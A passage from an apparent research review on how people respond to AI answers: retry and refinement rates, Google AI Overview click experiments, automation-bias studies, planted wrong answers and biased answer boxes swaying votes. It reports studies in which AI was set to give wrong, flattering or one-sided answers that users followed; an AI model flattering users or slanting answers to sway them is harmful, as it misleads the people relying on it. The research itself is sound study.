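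Irvine and colleagues ran their study on Chai, an app where people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. They were comparing ways of choosing responses, and they report only how much the retry rate changed, not the rate itself. Chai Research, which runs the app, says in an undated blog post about the same work that users retried about 20% of responses, edited 3% and rated 1%. The app was serving more than 70 million responses a day.

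That is a lot of retrying, but we can infer little from it about how people treat factual answers. Users come to Chai for stories and role-play, where they may retry because a line is dull or because they want to see another direction for the scene. Wrong advice about back pain may not seem dull, and someone who doesn't know it's wrong has no particular reason to retry. The study's chatbot was also built on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is small by today's standards, which probably gave users more reason to retry.

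The 20% is the share of responses that users retried, which can be very different from the share of users who ever retry. Conversations on Chai had about 11 responses on average. If each response had an independent 20% chance of a retry, 91% of conversations of that length would contain at least one. If a few enthusiasts did most of the retrying, the share would be far lower. Researchers could check this using the 50 million partial conversations that Irvine and colleagues released, which include a label for regeneration.

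A retry rate also doesn't determine the acceptance probability. In the model, a user moves on to another answer with probability (1 − a)c. If retrying were the only way to move on, a 20% retry rate would fit both users who accept 80% of responses and retry all the others, and users who accept 20% and retry a quarter of the rest.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to publish even a retry rate for their general-purpose assistants, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), last updated in October, breaks down ChatGPT messages by topic, region, age group and whether they concern work, but its charts don't cover regeneration. The companies probably have the numbers. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, lists regeneration among the behaviours its researchers observe when people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp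 and Messenger.

Companies can also change how often people retry. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in March that Character.AI, another role-play service, would limit "swipes", its name for regenerations, for users who don't pay. The size of the limit was unclear. The plan suggests that free users regenerate often enough for the computing power to matter. A limit also makes c depend partly on the price of a second answer, as well as on how patient or suspicious the user is.

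Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a poor substitute for retry rates. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give this kind of feedback. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses conversations with Claude, warns that people who rate responses are a self-selected group and may do so mainly when a response was notably good or bad. On Chai, 84.3% of ratings were four stars, the maximum. The ratings alone would suggest that users were happy with nearly every response, but users asked for a new version of about one in five.

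### Following up

Users who want a better answer can also tell the chatbot what to change. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used AI classifiers to look for 11 behaviours in 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January 2026. In 85.7% of the conversations, users refined earlier output instead of accepting the first response and moving to a new task.

Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, so its figure doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that people settle for the first answer. A person who asks about back pain, reads one paragraph and closes the tab isn't in the sample. If half of all conversations ended after one answer, refinement would occur in about 43% of the total. If 80% did, it would occur in only 17%. The overall rate therefore depends at least as much on the share of single-answer conversations as on Anthropic's figure.

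Two large public collections of chat logs could help fill this gap, though both come from unusual settings. WildChat contains a million conversations with ChatGPT models. Its users agreed to share their conversations on the Hugging Face website between April 2023 and May 2024 (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*). LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a demonstration site and from Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models.

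A count of single-answer conversations in these logs would still need careful interpretation. Someone who dislikes an answer may rephrase the question in a new chat, and the log would then show two conversations in which the user apparently settled for the first answer. People trying out a free demonstration may have no reason to improve an answer they don't need. The models in WildChat are also old. If newer ones make fewer obvious mistakes, people may now have less reason to follow up.

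Anthropic's measure is also limited because refining an answer doesn't necessarily mean doubting it. Someone who writes "Make that shorter" may believe the whole response. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, get closer to what users thought. In 108 conversations, they labelled every user message after the first by whether it contained feedback on the previous response. Negative feedback included rephrasing the request, pointing out an error (with or without a correction) and asking for something that was missing, as in "Could you label y-axis in this plot?"

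The user's second message contained feedback in 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations (58%) and 30 of 34 WildChat conversations (88%). Most of the feedback was negative, though a little was praise. Two people labelled a subset of the conversations, and their agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

These rates are probably much higher than those for chatbot users in general. Every conversation counted had a second user message, so these counts also leave out people who left after one answer. For LMSYS, Liu and colleagues also reused conversations in which an earlier team had found feedback. On Chatbot Arena, a user may see two answers side by side, so a second message there isn't always a reaction to a single answer.

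Feedback was even more common later in conversations, appearing in 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth onwards in the WildChat sample. One likely reason is that people who had what they wanted had already left, while those still trying to fix something stayed. If so, long conversations overrepresent dissatisfied users and are a poor basis for estimating how often people accept a first answer.

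Still, many people in the logs do reject a chatbot's first answer, though some do so for reasons unrelated to its truth, such as its length or format. For example, a user can spend ten messages improving the layout of a stretching programme without asking whether stretching is a good idea.

### Questioning and checking

Anthropic's study counted challenges separately from refinement. Users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning, and four times as likely to notice missing context, in conversations where they also refined the output. Refining an answer might lead people to think about it more critically. But careful people may tend to do both, or longer conversations may give any behaviour more chances to appear.

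The pattern was different when Claude produced a finished object, such as a document, an app or a piece of code, which happened in 12.3% of the conversations. Anthropic calls these objects artifacts. Users gave more direction in these conversations: they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 9.7 points more likely to refine the output. But they were less likely to evaluate what they got:

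| Behaviour | Difference when Claude made an artifact |
|---|---|
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checking facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |

The gaps are modest, and they come from comparing different conversations rather than the same people doing the same task with and without an artifact. Anthropic suggests that people may assume a polished artifact is correct, may use artifacts for tasks where facts matter less, such as designing an interface, or may check the result where Anthropic can't see it. The last explanation is especially plausible for code, since running a program is usually a better test than asking the chatbot whether it works.

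The same gap in the evidence exists for factual questions. Clicks on links in the answer might provide some evidence of checking, but Chang and colleagues note that chatbot users rarely click them.

Some users may not even read the first answer fully. Chang and colleagues tracked the eye and mouse movements of 59 online workers as they asked chatbots about unfamiliar topics. The workers paid most attention to text near the start of a response. Many went back and forth over the text, while others stopped partway through or barely read it. The study can't show how often people choose to follow up, because the workers were paid for a task that required at least three questions. But it suggests that the order of points within an answer matters, much as the order of results does on a search page. If the advice to keep moving is in the first sentence and the warning signs are in the last, some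 users will read the advice and miss the warning signs.

### Leaving an AI Overview

Search offers better evidence about checking, because the answer and the links are on the same page. The Pew browsing study mentioned earlier followed 900 US adults throughout March 2025. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, give a fuller account of it. The panel made 91,121 visits to Google search pages, and about 18% of searches produced an AI Overview. For each visit, the researchers recorded what the person did next:

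| Next action | With an AI Overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The remaining visits, about two-thirds in each group, led to another Google search or to a site that wasn't among the links. A person who doesn't click may therefore still look past the first answer. For example, someone who reads an Overview about back pain and then searches for "back pain bed rest" counts as not having clicked.

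Longer queries and questions tend to produce Overviews, and people who type them may behave differently even without one. The researchers used a logistic regression to control for a query's length, whether it began with a question word and whether it contained both a noun and a verb. The model also gave each panelist their own baseline, since some people click much more than others. The differences remained after these adjustments. For a short keyword query, the coefficients imply that an Overview is associated with slightly less than a 50% drop in the odds of clicking a result and about 1.6 times the odds of ending the session.

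The link between seeing an Overview and ending the session was weaker when the search was a question. The coefficients imply that, for a question without both a noun and a verb, the odds of stopping were only about 1.2 times as high with an Overview as without one. People who typed questions were more likely to stop even when there was no Overview, perhaps because an extract from a web page had already answered the question.

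Chapekis and colleagues say they can't make causal claims from these data. Their controls cover the wording of a query but not what the person needed. "Ibuprofen maximum dose" and "ibuprofen long term" have similar wording, but a person who types the first wants a number, while a person who types the second may want to read for an hour.

The measurements were also rough. The researchers collected the search pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the visits, so some people may not have seen the Overview recorded for them. If such errors were random, they would make the two groups look more alike than they were. And a session counted as over once someone had left the browser for five seconds, even if they had switched to a chatbot app to ask the same question.

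### Hiding the Overview

A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the US who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. For two weeks in early 2026, a browser extension left Google unchanged for one group, removed every AI Overview for a second group, and sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's chat-style search. The extension moved the other results up to fill the space left by each removed Overview. More than 95% of people in the first two groups didn't notice any change or weren't sure.

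Google produced an Overview for about 42% of these searches. The April draft of the study compares what happened when people saw it with what happened when the extension hid it:

| | Overview visible | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
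| Clicks per search, Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |

In searches that didn't trigger an Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension affected nothing else. Clicks on adverts didn't change noticeably. A revised analysis puts the effects slightly higher. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without a click by 34.5%.

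This is good evidence that AI answers cause people to visit fewer websites. It also shows that they aren't the main reason people don't click. With the Overview hidden, 54 of every 100 searches still ended without a click to an outside site, compared with 72 when it was visible. So roughly three-quarters of the searches without a click would probably have ended that way anyway. Of the 46 searches that would have led to a click, the Overview prevented the click in about 18.

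Agarwal and Sen's click rates are well above Pew's, even with an Overview on the page. Pew classified the next action after each page visit, whereas Agarwal and Sen counted all outside clicks from a search and required participants to be active desktop users. The size of the reduction is therefore more likely than the exact rates to apply to other people.

In their draft, Agarwal and Sen found an effect only when the Overview was at the top of the page, where it appeared more than 80% of the time. This fits the studies of ranked lists, in which the top position got the most attention. But Google chooses where to put each Overview, and it may put one lower when people are likely to want a website. Agarwal and Sen accept that they would have to randomize the position to separate the two explanations.

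Prominence may also help explain why a smaller study had a different result. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Schott, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested AI summaries in a search engine for social scientists. Each of the 30 participants used it with and without the summaries. They rarely expanded the summaries and clicked only slightly fewer results with them. They were also looking for papers and datasets to use in research, which no summary could replace.

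Agarwal and Sen's results for AI Mode are more tentative. People in the AI Mode group clicked 0.36 times per search on average, compared with 0.52 in the unchanged group, and 70% of their searches had no outside click, compared with 60%. These figures count a whole conversation as one search, which should have raised clicks per search. But many people dropped out or installed other software to get the ordinary results back, so those who remained weren't a random group.

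### Does stopping mean the user is satisfied?

If people stop because the answer met their need, taking the first answer is often just efficient. Search researchers tend to interpret stopping this way, as in click models where a satisfied user leaves. Developers of companion chatbots assume the opposite. Nie and colleagues treat a user's reply within ten minutes as a sign of a satisfying response, and Irvine and colleagues label the last response before a user leaves as unengaging. Someone who reads one good paragraph about back pain and closes the chat would count as a success under the search rule but a failure under the chatbot rule. Both rules suit the products they were made for, but neither measures whether the paragraph was correct.

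After two weeks, Agarwal and Sen asked participants to rate their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. People with and without Overviews gave nearly identical ratings, about 4 out of 5 on each question. In a later article, they conclude that Overviews reduce visits to other sites without measurably improving the user's experience.

People who lost Overviews didn't report being less satisfied or finding information harder to get, which weakens the argument that people click less because Overviews serve them better. But the survey could have missed a small difference. Its questions were about Google as a whole, while the extension changed fewer than half of the searches, and people who don't notice that Overviews are gone may not notice losing the few seconds they saved. The ratings also don't support the view that Overviews serve people worse,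 since people who saw them didn't report being worse off.

Agarwal and Sen found that people who clicked through to a site stayed about as long, and left immediately about as often, whether or not an Overview appeared. If Overviews mostly replaced quick visits to look up a fact, we would expect the remaining visits to be longer. Overviews may therefore be replacing some serious reading too, although time on a page is only a rough sign of how much someone learned.

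Hiding the Overview had a larger effect on people who were comfortable with AI tools, adding about 0.28 clicks per search, compared with about 0.15 for the others. The effect was also larger for people who trusted AI-generated information more, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. These results are consistent with people stopping at the Overview partly because they are used to relying on AI, whether or not a particular answer is reliable.

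A more basic weakness of ratings is that a user who believes a wrong answer is satisfied until something exposes the mistake, which may take longer than two weeks or never happen. For example, someone who rests in bed because an Overview recommended it might rate the search highly even if the rest slows their recovery.

### Which parts of the premise hold

The evidence that users rarely look past the first answer is strongest for the sources an AI answer cites. Pew found that users clicked one of these sources in 1% of visits, and Agarwal and Sen report that cited links drew about 8% of all clicks in their experiment. Users will therefore usually miss an error that they could discover only by opening a cited source.

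The claim is too strong for search as a whole. Even with an Overview visible, 28% of searches in the experiment led to at least one outside click, and many people in Pew's study searched again. Some of those clicks came from people who had already accepted the Overview and wanted more detail, so 28% isn't a direct estimate of (1 − a)c. But it's high enough that a model with c = 0 would be wrong for AI Overviews, which are closer to a list with a very prominent first item.

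The available rates for chatbots are mixed. Chai's users often retried, but they wanted entertainment. The rate at which Claude's users refined their output was also high, but it excludes everyone who left after one answer. The choice of answer probably matters most for people who ask a factual question, get a plausible reply and have no reason to suspect it, and neither rate covers them.

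## How often do people accept an AI answer that is wrong?

Experimenters plant errors in AI answers and count how many people follow them, because chat logs and browsing records don't usually record whether an answer was right. The proportion who follow the errors is an estimate of a_B, the chance that a user accepts a bad answer.

### Errors in the cockpit and the clinic

The idea of automation bias is older than chatbots. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, traces it to aviation and healthcare, which have long relied on automated tools. The study quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of mistake.

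People make an omission error when they miss a problem because an automated aid didn't detect it, and a commission error when they wrongly follow the aid's advice. Someone with back pain makes an omission error if they overlook a warning sign because a chatbot didn't mention it, and a commission error if they spend a week in bed because the chatbot recommended it.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a classic experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They kept a target centred with a joystick while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

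Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. On average they thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overrating the aid doesn't explain these errors.

The students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 events compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about 20% of events. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nevertheless treated the students' results as a warning about cockpit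 design.

Skitka then tested remedies on 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions or telling students beforehand that they must check them. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. A standing reminder that a chatbot can make mistakes may therefore do little by itself.

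Expertise offers some protection against wrong AI answers. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated, so the results show how radiologists respond to a supposed AI, and according to the review, the figures should not be applied directly to practice.

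Researchers had generally linked automation bias to doing several tasks at once, as pilots do. In their literature review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) also found it in single tasks, typically diagnosis, when the advice was complicated to check. This is closer to the situation of a chatbot user, who may have only one question but no easy way to check the answer. Few of the studies they reviewed reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

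### When the AI is almost always wrong

People who can't judge whether an answer is right can say they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to do so. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Online text rarely mentions such details, so language models tend to make them up. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

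Each experiment randomly assigned who had access to the AI. In the first, people could send it a question live. In the next three, people who asked for advice saw one of its recorded answers, and in the last, an answer appeared automatically. Some people in the last three experiments also gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

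| Experiment | "Don't know", without AI | "Don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
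| 4: automatic advice, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: automatic advice, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. Without money at stake, it also cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2% across the last three experiments. In the third experiment, for example, wrong answers rose from 40% to 87%. About 30 points of that increase correspond to the fall in "I don't know" answers and 17 to the fall in correct answers, so some people must have given up a correct answer that they knew or would have guessed.

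People also became more confident. In the second experiment, their average confidence rating rose from 29.6 out of 100 without AI to 75.9 with it.

People did a little better when they stood to gain or lose money. They asked for advice less often (4.53 times out of six in the third experiment, compared with 5.27 without money at stake) and got more answers right. In the third and fourth experiments, they also declined to answer slightly more often, but still far less often than people without AI. Under these payment rules, answering is worthwhile only for someone with at least an even chance of being right. At the rates in the third experiment, a person with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for a person without it.

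These experiments show how people respond to a wrong AI answer, but not how often they get one. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the model would get wrong. The newer models they tested from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all failed the hardest question but often got the others right. In everyday use, the same willingness to follow an AI would make people more accurate if the AI were usually right. Nobody has yet tested whether a reliable AI would reduce "I don't know" answers as much.

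They also argue that people's reliance on the advice can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. This goes too far, because whether it's sensible to trust a source depends on what a person could have known beforehand. Participants didn't know that the questions were a trap, and those who'd had good experiences with chatbots had some reason to expect a correct answer. The rise in confidence is harder to defend, since the questions were about obscure details and a fluent reply was the only new evidence.

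### Can people tell right answers from wrong ones?

An experiment that shows only wrong answers can't distinguish gullible users from those who follow every answer because doing so usually works. Shaw and Nave used a mix of correct and wrong answers. They were looking for "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's output with little scrutiny. They distinguish this from "cognitive offloading", in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as with a calculator.

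The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o randomly give either the right answer or the intuitive wrong one, with a short explanation.

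People with access to the AI chat opened it for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed about 80% of its wrong answers. That figure overstates the AI's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer without help. Accuracy is a better measure. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with access solved 71.0% when the AI was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Access to a wrong AI therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

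Access to the AI also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who got more wrong answers from it weren't significantly less confident. This matches the film experiments, although here the AI was right about half the time.

A later experiment offered 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told people after each puzzle whether they had been right. The share of wrong AI answers they rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed right answers slightly more often, 92.2% instead of 87.6%, so they had become more discerning as well as more sceptical. Their d′, the measure of discernment, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2.

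The experiment can't show how much of this came from the money and how much from the feedback. Feedback seems likely to have mattered, since money alone had a smaller effect in the film experiments, though the tasks were different. If so, that is discouraging for ordinary chatbot use, where people often don't learn whether an answer was right. Even with both money and feedback, people followed more than half of the wrong answers.

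### Does it help to show the evidence?

People might reject more errors if they could see where an answer came from. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of support with 162 people, who judged AI-generated answers about three articles on endangered animals. The answers gave details such as a study's location or main finding, and on average 30% of them were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by an AI.

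The acceptance rates below follow from the averages that they report, if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong:

| Support | Average time for a correct judgment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 60% |

People with the AI explanation were the fastest, but they accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the article. Their overall accuracy of 80.8% still wasn't significantly lower than the article group's 85.7%, because they hardly ever rejected a right answer. The explanation mainly made people more willing to accept answers, since all three groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ between 1.8 and 2.0).

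This result depends partly on how Irons and colleagues produced the explanations. They told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes explained why an answer was incorrect instead. But participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was right. An AI that actually looked for errors might have helped them more. The explanations did the most harm when an answer drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to an animal. These answers also take the longest to check by hand.

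Participants accepted wrong answers less often here than in the puzzle experiments, even with the AI explanation. One likely reason is that their only task was to look for errors, whereas most people who ask a chatbot a question want the answer.

### Who decides to check?

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested people in conditions closer to an ordinary search. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, press a button for a Google search or use any other source, while a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

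Checking was mostly a personal habit. Eighty-two people visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, while 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked it. The search button and the tracking probably encouraged checking, so people likely check less in everyday use. The low click rates for cited sources also suggest this.

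Visiting more ordinary websites didn't predict greater accuracy either. That may be because Yazan and colleagues made the questions difficult by choosing topics on which online sources conflict or are only partly correct. Consulting other AI tools did predict somewhat greater accuracy.

Half of the chatbots had a warm style. They opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended by offering to explore the topic further, but gave the same information as the neutral ones. People who used a warm chatbot had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer (p = 0.03), but were no less likely to check it.

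The paper presents this as warmth increasing overreliance, but the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large, though it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The simplest interpretation is that warmth makes people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it is right or wrong, much as the AI explanations did in the CSIRO study. The evidence for any effect is fairly weak, since it wasn't significant with all the answers combined. If the effect is real, a selector that favours friendly responses could raise a_B without changing the facts in the answers.

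### Rejecting good answers

Many people in the same experiments trusted the AI too little. Yazan and colleagues found that people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer even when it was right. In the CSIRO study, people with the three passages rejected about one in six right answers, possibly because the passages didn't always contain enough to confirm them.

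Research on human advice more often finds that people use advice too little. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review by Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), which found that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's, even when averaging the two would be more accurate. The results may differ from those for AI answers because people in the advice studies start with an estimate of their own, which may also explain the difference between the AI experiments compared earlier.

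### When is it reasonable to defer?

Shaw and Nave acknowledge that surrender isn't always irrational, since deferring to a system with a better record can be the best policy. In their experiment, people solved 45.8% of the puzzles alone, 71.0% when the AI was right, and 31.5% when it was wrong. At those rates, access to the AI raises average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 36% of the time. The AI in the experiment was right only about half the time, and access still raised average accuracy to about 51%.

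Users can also check an answer, but checking takes effort. Suppose that a share e of answers are wrong, that acting on a wrong answer costs the user L, and that a check costs k and catches a share d of errors. The expected cost of accepting every answer is eL. The expected cost of checking every answer is k + e(1 − d)L, because some errors still get through. Checking is therefore worthwhile when:

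e × d × L > k

If a check catches 80% of errors, this is how much time a wrong answer would have to waste before checking saved time on average:

| Share of answers that are wrong | One-minute check | Ten-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 hours 5 minutes | 20 hours 50 minutes |
| 5% | 25 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 30% | 4 minutes | 42 minutes |

By this standard, someone deciding whether to spend several days in bed should check even if only 1% of answers are wrong.

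Checks can also lead people to abandon right answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a check catches 40 of them but also makes the user reject 5% of the 950 right ones. The user avoids 40 mistakes and makes about 48 new ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the check does more harm than good even if it takes no time. Checking helps more when users can pick out the doubtful answers, but participants in the warmth study failed to do this.

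People therefore have less reason to check as AI systems improve, and the remaining errors will be more likely to get through. The share of answers that are both wrong and accepted is the error rate times the share of wrong answers that users accept (e × a_B). If a better model cut the error rate from 10% to 4%, but users checked less and accepted 80% of wrong answers instead of 50%, accepted errors would fall from 5% to 3.2% of all answers. They would have fallen to 2% if users had kept checking as before.

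The calculation treats each answer separately, so it misses any effect on the user's own skills. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real. Talking to an AI improved their accuracy by 21% on average while they had its help, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15.3%. The study was small, and its chatbot aimed to persuade people rather than teach them. If the effect is general, though, people who defer to the AI could become less able to notice when it is wrong, even if deferring makes sense on each question.

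Users also can't easily know the value of e. They may have a rough idea of how often a chatbot is right overall, but errors aren't spread evenly across questions. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time and its user accepts everything it writes about films. This works well for plots and release dates but badly for the colour of a turtle, and the user may not be able to tell from the replies which kind of question they have asked.

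## Does a single answer sway people more than a ranked list?

A fair test would show two groups the same biased claims, one group in a ranked list and the other in a single answer, and compare how far each group's views moved. But most experiments change the content along with the format. People who get an AI answer usually see a claim that the comparison group never sees, so it is hard to tell whether they were swayed by the claim itself or by getting it as a single answer.

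### Biased lists, boxes and voices

Epstein and Robertson (2015) reported that biased search results could shift the voting preferences of undecided people, by up to 80% in some demographic groups. They called this the search engine manipulation effect. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked whether a single answer can do the same.

In three experiments, 1,736 Americans read short, neutral biographies of two candidates for prime minister of Australia and chose a candidate. They then looked for information on a mock search engine or voice assistant, and chose again. In the first experiment, everyone saw search results that favoured one candidate, and half the participants also saw an answer box with the same slant above the results. The second used balanced results, with or without a slanted box. In the third, people picked one, four or six questions from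 a list of ten and heard a simulated Alexa answer them.

The table shows how far people moved towards the favoured candidate. Vote manipulation power is the percentage increase in the number of people who would vote for that candidate. The last column is the average movement on a scale from −5 to +5.

| What people got | Vote manipulation power | Movement on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Biased list | 44.1% | 1.96 |
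| Biased list and biased box | 48.7% | 1.89 |
| Balanced list and biased box | 38.6% | 0.89 |
| One biased spoken answer | 43.8% | 1.09 |
| Four biased spoken answers | 59.5% | 2.42 |
| Six biased spoken answers | 65.8% | 2.46 |

The box added little to a list that was already biased. The difference between 44.1% and 48.7% could easily be chance, and people who saw the box moved no further on the scale. But a biased box above balanced results shifted votes by 38.6%, while people who saw only the balanced results didn't change their votes significantly.

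The lone box shifted nearly as many votes as the biased list, but it had less than half the effect on the scale. One likely reason is that a vote has only two values. Someone who moves from −5 to +5 changes their vote, but so does someone who moves from −1 to +1, and people who know almost nothing about either candidate may need only a small shift. So a biased list may create stronger preferences even if a single answer wins almost as many votes.

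But it is easier to win those votes with a single answer. People with the biased list spent about four minutes searching and clicked about four results on average, while an answer box takes seconds to read. Anyone trying to sway voters would also have to alter only one answer instead of thirty results.

The rows come from separate experiments, and the spoken answers were about a different election, so small differences between them mean little.

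### What a 39% shift means

Vote manipulation power is a relative measure:

(votes after − votes before) / votes before

If 100 undecided voters start evenly split, a vote manipulation power of 39% raises the favoured candidate's votes by 39%, from 50 to 69.5. This means a net one voter in five or so has switched, not two in five as the 39% might suggest.

The result also depends on how many people supported the candidate at first. The same 19.5 votes would be a 97.5% increase for a candidate who began with 20. In one group of eight people, vote manipulation power was 300%, which would happen if the favoured candidate's supporters rose from two to eight. Epstein and colleagues mark that figure as questionable.

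A rise of almost 20 percentage points is still large, but these participants were easy to sway. Epstein and colleagues chose a foreign election so that people would have no opinion about the candidates. In the voice experiment, average familiarity with the candidates was barely above 1 on a 10-point scale, so one spoken answer may have given people the only policy difference they knew of. In one case, participants heard that a candidate wanted a stronger relationship with the United States, while his opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China. An American who knows little else about the two men could reasonably prefer the first.

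The bias in the boxes was also blatant. One began, "Julia Gillard is the better candidate." The participants were online workers making a choice that had no consequences for them, just after they had read or heard the answers. Epstein and colleagues cite other teams' replications of the effect of biased lists, but the figures for single answers come from one research group.

By one estimate, biased answers could shift more than 2.9 million votes in a US election with 150 million voters, 10% of them undecided. The estimate assumes that every undecided voter relies on these answers, that all the answers favour the same candidate and that the effect lasts until election day.

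Opinion shifts look smaller on political issues in people's own country. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured UK adults' agreement with statements about UK politics on a percentage scale. Its results imply that one written message from an AI moved agreement by about 7 points and a conversation by about 10, even though the researchers had told the AI to persuade. The conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% more with another, so much of the persuasion can happen after the first answer.

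### When people notice the bias

To avoid leading questions, Epstein and colleagues asked only whether anything had "bothered" participants, and searched the replies for words such as "skewed". People who noticed the bias in a list moved further towards the favoured candidate than people who didn't. With a lone box, the opposite happened:

| What people got | Vote manipulation power if they noticed | If they didn't |
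|---|---|---|
| Biased list | 68.8% | 39.5% |
| Biased list and biased box | 76.9% | 40.7% |
| Balanced list and biased box | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Four biased spoken answers | 21.7% | 75.0% |
| Six biased spoken answers | 63.3% | 67.4% |

Epstein and colleagues attribute this to habit. People learn from many simple searches that higher results are better, so they may assume a one-sided ranking is fair, but they have had no such training with a single answer.

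The reversal could also reflect how much people read. People who open many pages from a biased list are more likely to notice the slant, but they also take in more one-sided material, whereas those who read widely beneath a biased box find the other side. The reversal is only suggestive, because just 23 people noticed the bias of the lone box, and the difference was not significant with six spoken answers.

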